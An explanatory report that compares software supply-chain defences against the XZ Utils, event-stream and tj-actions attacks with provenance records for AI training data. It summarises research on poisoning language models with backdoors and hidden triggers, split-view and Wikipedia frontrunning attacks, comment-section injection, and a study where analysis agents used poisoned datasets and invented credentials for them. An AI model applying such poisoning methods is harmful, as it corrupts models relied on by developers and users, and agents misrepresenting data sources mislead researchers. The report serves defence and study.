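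Vincent Bernat raised a good objection to this check in a Debian mailing-list discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024). He argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the altered file there too. Someone replied that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives. The file would have had more chances to cause trouble or attract attention in the repository. Still, Collin missed the harmful Landlock change there, so its discovery would not have been guaranteed.

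### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source in the same way always produces a bit-for-bit identical program. Several independent parties can then compile the source and compare their results with the published program. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) describes how a user could refuse to download a program until those parties agree. This protects against attacks such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, where the attacker inserted malicious code during each build.

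Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build does not protect against a tampered source archive, because every honest rebuilder gets the same backdoor.

Malka proposes a variation that starts from two sources:

1. Build XZ from the maintainer's archive, as NixOS has to.
2. Once the other tools are available, build it again from GitHub's snapshot of the repository.
3. Compare the two compiled libraries and investigate if they differ.

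This avoids most false alarms. Extra documentation and honestly generated build files should not change the compiled library, so any remaining differences are ones that affect the program.

When Malka tested the method on the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical because the backdoor had not installed itself on NixOS. After Malka changed a setting to activate it, the library from the malicious archive was 258 kilobytes, while the other was 210. Malka acknowledges that the method would not have discovered the backdoor without this change. The test therefore supports using the method on the systems an attacker targets, in this case Debian and Fedora, but not relying on a NixOS check to protect their users.

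The method also requires programs that build reproducibly. XZ did so in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023, but in 12 of them, one or two other packages in the basic build environment did not. The method assumes that the first copy of XZ, which might be malicious, cannot interfere with the second build. Malka considers such interference possible but extremely complex.

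For event-stream, rebuilding flatmap-stream from GitHub would have produced a package that differed from the one on npm. The tj-actions attacker changed which files users ran, so rebuilding from those files would have reproduced the malicious code. But GitHub Actions often include a bundled file alongside its source code, and a rebuild can reveal code added only to the bundle.

### Signatures and pinned hashes

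To sign a release, a maintainer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. Jia Tan's signatures on the malicious archives were genuine, so they passed this check. Signatures would not have stopped the event-stream attack either, because the people who published the packages were authorized to publish them.

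Commit signatures are more useful against impostors. The tj-actions attacker stole access tokens, which normally don't include a developer's private signing key, and disguised one commit as a bot's. If the project had required a valid signature from the claimed author, that commit would probably have stood out.

Lins and colleagues also suggest a public log of releases, where a maintainer could notice a release that someone else signed with a stolen key. Jia Tan's releases would have looked normal in that log. The log is more useful if each entry also names the exact version of the source, because then anyone can rebuild the release from that source and compare the result with the published release.

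A user who pins a dependency records its exact hash and refuses any other version. Unlike a version label, a hash matches only one version, so users who had pinned changed-files to a clean commit would have kept running that commit. If changed-files had pinned the reviewdog component, the attack would not have spread along that route. But a pinned component can refer to another component by label, so every dependency in the chain has to be pinned.

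Pinning doesn't protect a user who pins a malicious file. The NixOS definition of XZ included the archive's hash, which only ensured that everyone who built it got the same backdoored archive. Pinning would have protected a project that used event-stream until its developers accepted an update that brought in the malicious version.

Waiting a week before each update would still have protected users from the altered reviewdog and changed-files labels, but not from the XZ Utils or event-stream attacks, which went unreported for more than a month.

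### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that sets increasing levels of protection for builds:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Prevents mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
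| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from their steps | Also makes tampering during the build much harder |

SLSA 1.2, the current version, came out in November 2025. It adds a separate Source Track for how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA recommends in-toto, another security framework, as the format for attestations. In-toto can also assign each step in a supply chain to particular people and check that the steps connect without gaps. Checking only who performed each step would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had permission to make releases. The rules would also have had to require that everything in the release archive came from an earlier, recorded step.

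An attestation records a package's hash, the platform that built it and the source that went into it. A user or distribution checks these against what they expect. A distribution that accepted only archives built by a trusted platform from the XZ repository would have rejected the ones Jia Tan uploaded.

This would have made the attack harder, but not impossible. A maintainer controls the build instructions, which can fetch files from outside the repository. SLSA does not currently guarantee that the attestation lists all such files, so an auditor would also have to read the instructions, which would at least be on record.

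SLSA's own analysis of event-stream concludes that attestations would have prevented this kind of attack if users had required them for every dependency. An attestation for flatmap-stream, the malicious dependency, would have shown either the wrong builder or a mismatch with the source. Every dependency needs its own attestation because a package's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies, so event-stream could have had a perfect attestation while depending on flatmap-stream.

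SLSA's new Source Track might have helped with tj-actions, but build attestations would not have, because tj-actions had no separate build. SLSA's *Source* requirements forbid moving or deleting release tags. They also provide attestations of which branch a commit was on when it was approved, so a user who required these could have refused the malicious commits from forks. This protection would fail if the stolen token let the attacker turn it off.

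### Review by a second person

The highest level of the Source Track requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch. SLSA (2025) calls this the strongest control against many kinds of source tampering, but says it is controversial because small projects can find it very difficult. XZ Utils, for example, had a single exhausted maintainer before Jia Tan arrived.

Under this rule, Jia Tan could not have added the test files alone. The second reviewer would still have seen unreadable test files, which the project normally contains. Kekäläinen thinks only another XZ developer could have found it odd that the commit added test data without test code. If Collin is right about the test script, that was normal too.

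No check of origin would have flagged these files either, because a trusted maintainer had put them in the public repository. Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves, so that a reviewer can read the commands and a machine can run them. This would have addressed the problem directly, but XZ's older test files were partly handmade, so the project would have needed a way to recreate them.

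The reviewer could also be part of the attack. SLSA allows pseudonymous contributors, and the XZ attacker may have controlled several identities. If two of them had become maintainers, one could have approved the other's changes. Lins and colleagues discuss requiring proof of identity from maintainers, as Debian does through in-person meetings. They warn that attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and that publishing real names could endanger developers of privacy tools in some countries.

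A second reviewer of event-stream would have seen a new dependency whose GitHub files looked harmless. In the tj-actions attack, a review rule could have covered the disguised commit but would not have covered the moved labels. SLSA requires approval of the final version, including anything added during review. But it lets projects exempt trusted bots, and the tj-actions attacker exploited this kind of trust. An exemption is safe only if the project verifies that the bot made every change in the proposal.

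### The verdicts

In this table, "block" means the check would have kept the harmful code from running, "signal" means it would have shown something for a person to investigate, and "pass" means it would have found nothing wrong. The verdicts assume that someone enforced the check and that the attacker did not adapt to it.

| Check | XZ Utils | event-stream | tj-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare archive with repository | Signal: the altered file appears, among dozens of harmless ones | Signal: the npm package has code missing from GitHub | Pass: there is no separate archive |
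| Build from repository | Block: nothing extracts the hidden code | Block, if it covers flatmap-stream: the GitHub files were harmless | Pass: users already ran files from GitHub |
| Reproducible build | Pass from the archive alone; signal if compared with a repository build on a targeted system | Signal: a rebuild from GitHub does not match npm | Pass, unless the malicious code is only in a bundled file |
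| Signature | Pass: Jia Tan's signature was valid | Pass: the publishers had the right to publish | Signal for the disguised commit, if the project requires signed commits |
| Build attestation | Block, if distributions require a hosted build from the repository | Block, if users require it for every dependency | Pass: there is no separate build |
| Source attestation and fixed labels | Pass: a trusted maintainer committed the test files | Pass: flatmap-stream's repository looked clean | Block, unless the stolen token can turn off the protection |
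| Pinned hash | Pass: the hash matches the malicious archive | Block until the project updates, then pass | Block for users who pinned a clean commit |
| Second reviewer | Signal at best for the test files; pass for the build file | Signal at best: a new, little-known dependency | Pass for the moved labels; signal for the disguised commit |

### What has changed since 2024

The tools for checking provenance have improved more than the rules about using them. In July 2025, Google launched OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds packages from the public registries PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript) and Crates.io (Rust). Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the service compares its result with the published package after removing harmless differences, such as file compression. If they match, it publishes an attestation at SLSA's Build Level 3, with no work required from the package's maintainer.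 At launch, it had attestations for thousands of packages.

OSS Rebuild would not issue an attestation for a package like the malicious flatmap-stream, because its published code was not in the repository. But a missing attestation is a weak warning while most packages don't have one. The service began with many of the most popular packages, and flatmap-stream was obscure. Google also monitors the builds for unusual behaviour and says this can help detect backdoors like the one in XZ, though Suozzo reports no test on that attack. According to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*, Google also listed tj-actions among the threats the service addresses. It is less clear how the service would do so, since GitHub's automation components are not in the three registries it covers.

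Nix, the package system behind NixOS, has the best figures for reproducible builds. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) cites a reproducibility rate above 90% across more than 80,000 packages, which leaves up to about 8,000 that nobody can check this way. The underlying study covered 2017 to 2023, so the rate is not a response to XZ. The paper introduces a system that collects signed build results from independent users and shows where the results differ. It had gathered more than 150,000 reports by early 2026, but its rollout was still gradual and it relied on one central server. Malka has also submitted the two-source check for XZ to the Nix developers as a proof of concept.

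Kekäläinen reports that 93% of Debian's source packages were in version control on Debian's own platform in late 2025. The exceptions included basic packages such as Bash and Coreutils. This figure measures where packagers keep their files, not whether Debian builds from the original project's repository. Debian still did not enforce a match between a package's repository and the version its developers uploaded, and Kekäläinen knew of no Debian system that verified whether the original source came from the project it named.

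The PostgreSQL database project made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can rebuild an archive from the repository and check that it matches the published one. Users still get ready-made build files, but each project has to make its own archives reproducible. XZ Utils still publishes archives that contain generated files, and Collin now signs those archives.

Adopting every standard would still leave gaps. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) analysed 106 reports on the XZ, SolarWinds and Log4j incidents and compared the attackers' techniques with 73 security tasks from ten frameworks. They found three useful tasks that none of the frameworks included. One was making open-source projects sustainable, which is especially relevant to XZ.

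### Source or identity?

Linking the published file to its source would have protected against these attacks better than knowing who made the file. For XZ Utils and event-stream, every lasting "block" in the table comes from that link. Signatures would have confirmed that the malicious releases came from people with permission to publish them. Against tj-actions, the most reliable protection for users was a pinned hash, which fixes the content no matter who controls the account. Identity checks still help against outsiders with stolen access, but they could not show that a trusted maintainer was dishonest.

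SLSA reflects this in its principle "Trust code, not individuals", because people make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act maliciously, whereas code stays the same and others can analyse it. The XZ test files are a difficult case for this principle because no reviewer could read them, although they were public and unchanged and their origin was correctly recorded. A link to the source is only as good as the review of that source. It would have stopped this attack because the build file had been altered, even though no one would have understood what the test files contained.

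## What would equivalent provenance checks be for training data?

The software checks that worked best tied a published file to the source code behind it. Training data have no such repository to be rebuilt from. Web pages change without notice, preference labels exist only as the answers people gave, and developers filter and rewrite text before training on it. The closest equivalent is a record that the developer creates when each item arrives and keeps updating until the item enters a training run.

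### What a usable record holds

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the item | Confirm that the text used in training is the text that arrived |
| Source address | Return to the page and find other items from it |
| Collection time | Look up the page's edit history and find what else arrived then |
| Supplier, and the supplier's own sources | Find everything that one organization or person provided |
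| Every transformation | Distinguish cleaning from tampering, and repeat the cleaning |
| Model and instructions behind any synthetic text | Find all the text from a model that later proves to be compromised |
| Training stage | Connect items that different teams used |

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the second and third fields. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code asks developers to document how they obtained public training data, for example by recording the URL of each scraped page and the date and time. The code gives the risk of poisoning as the reason.

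Banerjee and Aarne add the model that generated each synthetic sample. They consider this critical because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs. But the model's name would not be enough to separate the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues from the clean ones, because Qwen3-8B generated both. An auditor would also need the instructions given to the model.

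Provenance checks have to cover transformations of the data because poison can survive them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested the effect of rewriting web text with a language model, which some developers now do to improve its quality. Rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Rewritten text has a new hash and no web address of its own, so its provenance record has to point to the original page.

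Most other processing steps are ordinary programs. An auditor who has the raw data can rerun a filter and compare the hashes of the results, which is the nearest thing to a reproducible build. This would expose a document added after filtering. The check works poorly when a language model rewrites the data, because the model may not produce the same text twice.

The records also need protection. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only ledger. One common way to build such a ledger is to make each entry's hash depend on the one before:

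hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone edits an old entry, every later hash changes. Someone outside the team must keep a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise whoever controls the ledger could recompute the whole chain.

### Grouping an invented ledger by origin

The following ledger is invented. The hashes are shortened, and each row could stand for one document or a whole batch.

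| Entry | Hash | Collected (2026) | Source | Supplier | Written by | Changes | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 4 February | blog.example/soil | Own crawl | Page owner | Text extracted | Pretraining |
| 2 | a90b | 4 February | blog.example/soil, comment 12 | Own crawl | Account "fern22" | Text extracted | Pretraining |
| 3 | 15d4 | 2 March | Delivery N-7 | Northgate, from Alder Data | Model M, instructions 31 | None | Supervised fine-tuning |
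| 4 | e3f8 | 9 April | Delivery N-9 | Northgate, from its own staff | Human annotators | Duplicates removed | Supervised fine-tuning |
| 5 | 62aa | 20 May | Delivery K-2 | Kestrel Labels, from Alder Data | Human annotators | Names removed | Preference training |
| 6 | b07c | 3 June | recipes.example/bread, comment 4 | Own crawl | Account "fern22" | Text extracted | Mid-training |

Suppose a reviewer finds a suspicious answer in entry 3. Sorting by direct supplier groups it with entry 4, since both came through Northgate, while sorting by original producer groups it with entry 5. Entries 3 and 5 arrived 11 weeks apart, through different companies, and went to different training stages, so two teams checking their own data would have had no reason to connect them. The auditor can search both deliveries for a shared phrase, or train a test model without either. Detecting the split attack of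 Sanderson and colleagues would require this kind of search.

One suspicious part is enough to lead the auditor to the others, so entry 5 doesn't have to look wrong. If no part is suspicious, the ledger still reduces the number of combinations to test. The 1,000 batches in the earlier example form 499,500 pairs, but if they came from 40 original producers, there would be only 780 pairs of producers to test. The collection times also provide the trustworthy dates that Wang and Feizi's time-based voting requires.

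### Web data that change after somebody lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that the images can change after the dataset's maintainer first views them. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it, even though the maintainer originally saw something harmless. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. In each of ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.02% to 0.79% of the images.

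Published hashes let the downloader detect the switch and discard any image that doesn't match. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets included hashes, and for each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

Web pages also change for legitimate reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, many of them probably because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Requiring an exact hash match would therefore discard 62% of the images that are still available. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

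Hashes don't help if the poison is already in the data when the dataset's maintainer copies it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it shortly beforehand. Editors may remove the change within hours, but it stays in the snapshot, and everyone who later downloads that snapshot gets a file with a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower.

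Wikipedia could counter this second attack, called frontrunning, by making its snapshots harder to predict or by leaving time to correct them. If it copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of them would be safe from a randomly timed edit, because editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would protect more articles. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the share that survives from half to a tenth. A developer that knows when each article was collected could apply the same corrections later, using Wikipedia's public edit history.

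Both versions rely on an editor recognising the edit as bad. If part of a staged attack reads like an ordinary improvement to an article, editors would leave it in, however long the delay.

Even a hash is of little use for general web crawls because, according to the NSA guidance, nobody has curated an original version to compare a crawled page against. The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources instead, for instance by trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

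### Why a website's name is too coarse

Counting websites assumes that different sites have different authors, but many pages carry text from people who don't own them. The July 2026 study of computational propaganda measured how much of this reaches a training corpus through comment sections. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and then simulated adding comments to saved copies, so they posted nothing on real websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

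| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the researchers reproduced. This comparison slightly overstates an attacker's reach, since reaching 0.13% of the corpus would require commenting on every page that allows it. Still, comments are a large enough source to deserve their own provenance records. Advertisements don't need them, at least in crawls like Common Crawl's, because their text loads separately and never appears in the saved page.

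The added comments averaged 37.5 words, and the filters were applied to whole pages. If a developer records only the domain, any comment on a respectable site will seem as trustworthy as the site, and a bad comment will make everything the site's owner wrote seem suspect. In the invented ledger, sorting by website would group entry 2 with the blog's owner and miss its connection to entry 6. The record should therefore cover each region of a page and include the account that wrote it, if there is one.

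Often there isn't one. WordPress was the platform on 85.2% of the pages with comments, and in a local test its default settings accepted anonymous comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three measures that don't need a name:

- extract comments separately, then drop them or filter them more strictly
- give less weight to pages with open submission forms
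- compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag newly added comments

The third would also help against parts that arrive months apart, because it dates each comment separately from the page around it. Most new comments are honest, however, so a recent date is a reason to examine a comment, not evidence that it is poisoned. The inclusion estimate comes from one filtering pipeline, and other developers' pipelines may keep more or fewer comments.

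### Testing one origin at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used provenance to decide which data to test together. Their method needs a small set of trusted examples and works as follows:

1. Divide the untrusted data by a feature of its origin, such as the device or account that supplied it.
2. For one group, train a model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that group.
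3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group does better, remove the group permanently. Then move to the next group.

A second version works without trusted examples. It splits every group in half, trains on one half and evaluates on the other. To test a group, it removes that group's half from the evaluation data as well as from training, because otherwise poisoned examples would affect the score used to detect them. An auditor needs a record of where the examples came from to find the matching half. In a small simulation with 200 good points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from training alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%. After the researchers also removed it from the evaluation data, accuracy rose to 93%.

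The main experiments simulated a network of sensors and a simple classifier choosing between two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent when each device supplied 50 examples. RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) is an older method that tests examples without grouping them by origin.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
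|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

Grouping helped a lot once the attack was large. With few compromised devices, it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it mistakenly removed honest devices, each time discarding 50 good examples. The results also depend on the convenient assumption that compromised devices sent only poison and honest devices sent none.

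This version of the test would miss a backdoor even if a single supplier delivered all the poisoned data. The poison in these experiments lowered overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. To detect a backdoor, the auditor would have to compare the two models on the harmful behaviour itself, and would therefore need to know roughly what that behaviour is.

With that change, as in the two-part credit example, testing groups one at a time would find a joint effect if the attack needs both groups, but not if either one is enough. For heavily poisoned data, Baracaldo and colleagues also suggest adding each group separately to trusted data, but this variant would miss parts that work only in combination.

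They assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work. A ledger can partly fill this gap. If it shows that two suppliers both bought from Alder Data, the auditor can remove both deliveries at once and detect the effect whether the parts are complementary or redundant. This requires one training run per group, which is feasible for fine-tuning data from 40 producers but not for repeated pretraining of a large model.

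### A provenance audit for AI agents that analyse data

The most striking recent result for a "provenance audit" concerns poisoned data that AI agents analyse, rather than training data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studied agents that search for public datasets and analyse them to answer a research question, and the poisoned data affected the agents' conclusions.

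In one study, researchers altered datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and placed them among genuine ones where Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI agents would find them. In the first 450 runs, 49.56% ended with a poisoned result and no warning, and the agents flagged a problem in only 6%.

A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions. The first used a one-sentence request, the second also told the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist, and the third added the audit to those instructions.

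| Outcome | Request only | Scientist instructions | With audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Poison reached the results, with or without a warning | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the poisoning at least partly | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run ended in a poisoned result without a warning, compared with 16.67% of runs under the scientist instructions alone. The audit also advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%.

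Only two of the audit's five checks assess a dataset's reputation, by looking at whether credible papers cite it and whether it has downloads, stars or similar signs of use. The other three look for statistical oddities, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone manipulated the data. Disagreement with related datasets was by far the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical oddities. The experiment therefore supports combining checks of origin with checks of content, but it is weak evidence for relying on records of origin alone.

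No run involved poison split into parts, either. Each poisoned dataset was complete and contradicted genuine data on the same subject, so comparing the two could reveal the poison. Looking for contradictions wouldn't expose Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which contradict nothing. One observation is still relevant to training data. Agents sometimes gave the poisoned dataset credentials it didn't have, and one described it as a pre-registered study. A developer who uses agents to vet sources should have them check signed records instead of relying on their impressions of a description file.

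### Proposals and official guidance

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) describes an early design for signed training data. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a file that describes the data and contains hashes of the examples and their labels. A public ledger stores the manifest. For a large dataset, the manifest contains a hash for each fixed-length chunk, so a training program can check the data piece by piece. The developer verifies the data and software before training and then writes a manifest for the finished model. Because each manifest can refer to earlier ones, an auditor can trace a model back to its datasets, or start from a bad dataset and find every model that used it.

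Stokes and colleagues say that matching hashes assure the system's integrity. That holds only from signing onward, so it doesn't cover data poisoned before then.

The NSA-led guidance asks for signed data at every training stage, including fine-tuning and preference training. The original data has a signature, and each person who later revises it signs the revision. If someone permanently crops an image, for example, the database should store the result as a new entry and describe the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run should stop and a full audit should start. For photographs and other media, the guidance also recommends Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about who made or edited a file.

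It also advises buyers to require formal certification from data suppliers. But the supplier certifies only that the data contain no *known* compromised material, and could honestly sign that for every part of a staged attack.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers of the most advanced models use storage that nobody can overwrite, require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, keep copies in separate locations, re-hash the data regularly and log every filter it passes through. For purchased data, they call for research into records that show who handled the data at each step before delivery. Such records would supply the "from Alder Data" in the invented ledger, a detail that a developer cannot observe for itself.

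In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from January, Davidson compares three levels of security:

| Level | Audit the finished model | Prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model | Track all training data in a tamper-proof way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

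Davidson argues that Plan A stops an attacker from inserting untracked data and lets auditors use the saved data when they examine the model. He expects Plan B to be inadequate in the long run, because an auditor without the data would have to search for a hidden trigger that could be anything. He also thinks companies may have to start building the infrastructure well before the danger is serious. This argument is reasonable, but it is a judgment about future systems, and no experiment has yet compared auditors with and without a complete ledger.

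To keep out untracked data, the training program itself has to refuse any file whose hash isn't in the ledger. Otherwise, the ledger could describe the approved data accurately while the model trained on something else.

### What developers have adopted

There is little public evidence of adoption. The clearest figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six, including four in the widely used LAION family, then began publishing hashes. The researchers also added hash checking to the most popular download tool, but users have to turn it on.

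Forethought suspects that the leading model developers are at Plan C, though this is Davidson's impression and not a survey result. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists the broad categories of data the company used, but outsiders can't determine from it whether the company could trace a single example to its supplier. Developers of some open models publish far more, including their exact sources and filtering tools. This lets outsiders audit the corpus, but it also gives attackers a list of places to target and filters to practise against. A company could reduce this conflict by keeping the ledger private and giving an outside auditor only its latest hash, which doesn't reveal the contents but can be used to detect later changes to them.

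Standards are further along than disclosures. The UK code was meant to feed into a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, which published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. Publication doesn't show how many developers follow the standard.

### What valid records leave open

A complete and accurate provenance record shows where an item came from, but not why someone made it. According to the NSA guidance, Content Credentials have a similar limit, since they provide context but can't by themselves show whether content is true. The early patches to XZ Utils also had accurate records, but those records didn't show why the contributor wrote them.

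Insiders are a harder case because an employee who is allowed to add data can validly sign a poisoned batch, just as Jia Tan validly signed the malicious XZ archives. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume honest maintainers. The signature is more useful after the poisoning is discovered, when investigators can use it to find every other batch that the same employee approved.

Data records need fairly little storage. If documents average 1,000 tokens and each ledger entry takes 500 bytes, the ledger for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up about 5 terabytes, a small amount for a company that can train on that much text. Recording comments separately or keeping the original pages would increase this. Saved copies of the model take up much more space. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the model's state at every training step and warn of major storage bottlenecks. For a model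 with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 100,000 steps would need 1.6 petabytes for the weights alone.

Staff time may cost more than storage. Approvals, signatures and access limits slow researchers down, and Banerjee and Aarne think this delay is keeping companies from adopting such measures. Copyright or privacy rules may also require a developer to delete a document. The remaining hash can prove that another copy matches, but an investigator can't recover the text from it.

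The most important limit for staged poisoning is that one person can appear under several names. If "fern22" had posted the second comment from a new account, the invented ledger would have listed two unrelated contributors. Developers can reduce this problem for purchased data, because suppliers have contracts, bank accounts and owners, and a buyer can ask who their subcontractors are. Someone commenting anonymously on two websites provides no such information, so grouping by origin is likely to work much better for fine-tuning and preference data than for pretraining data from the open web.
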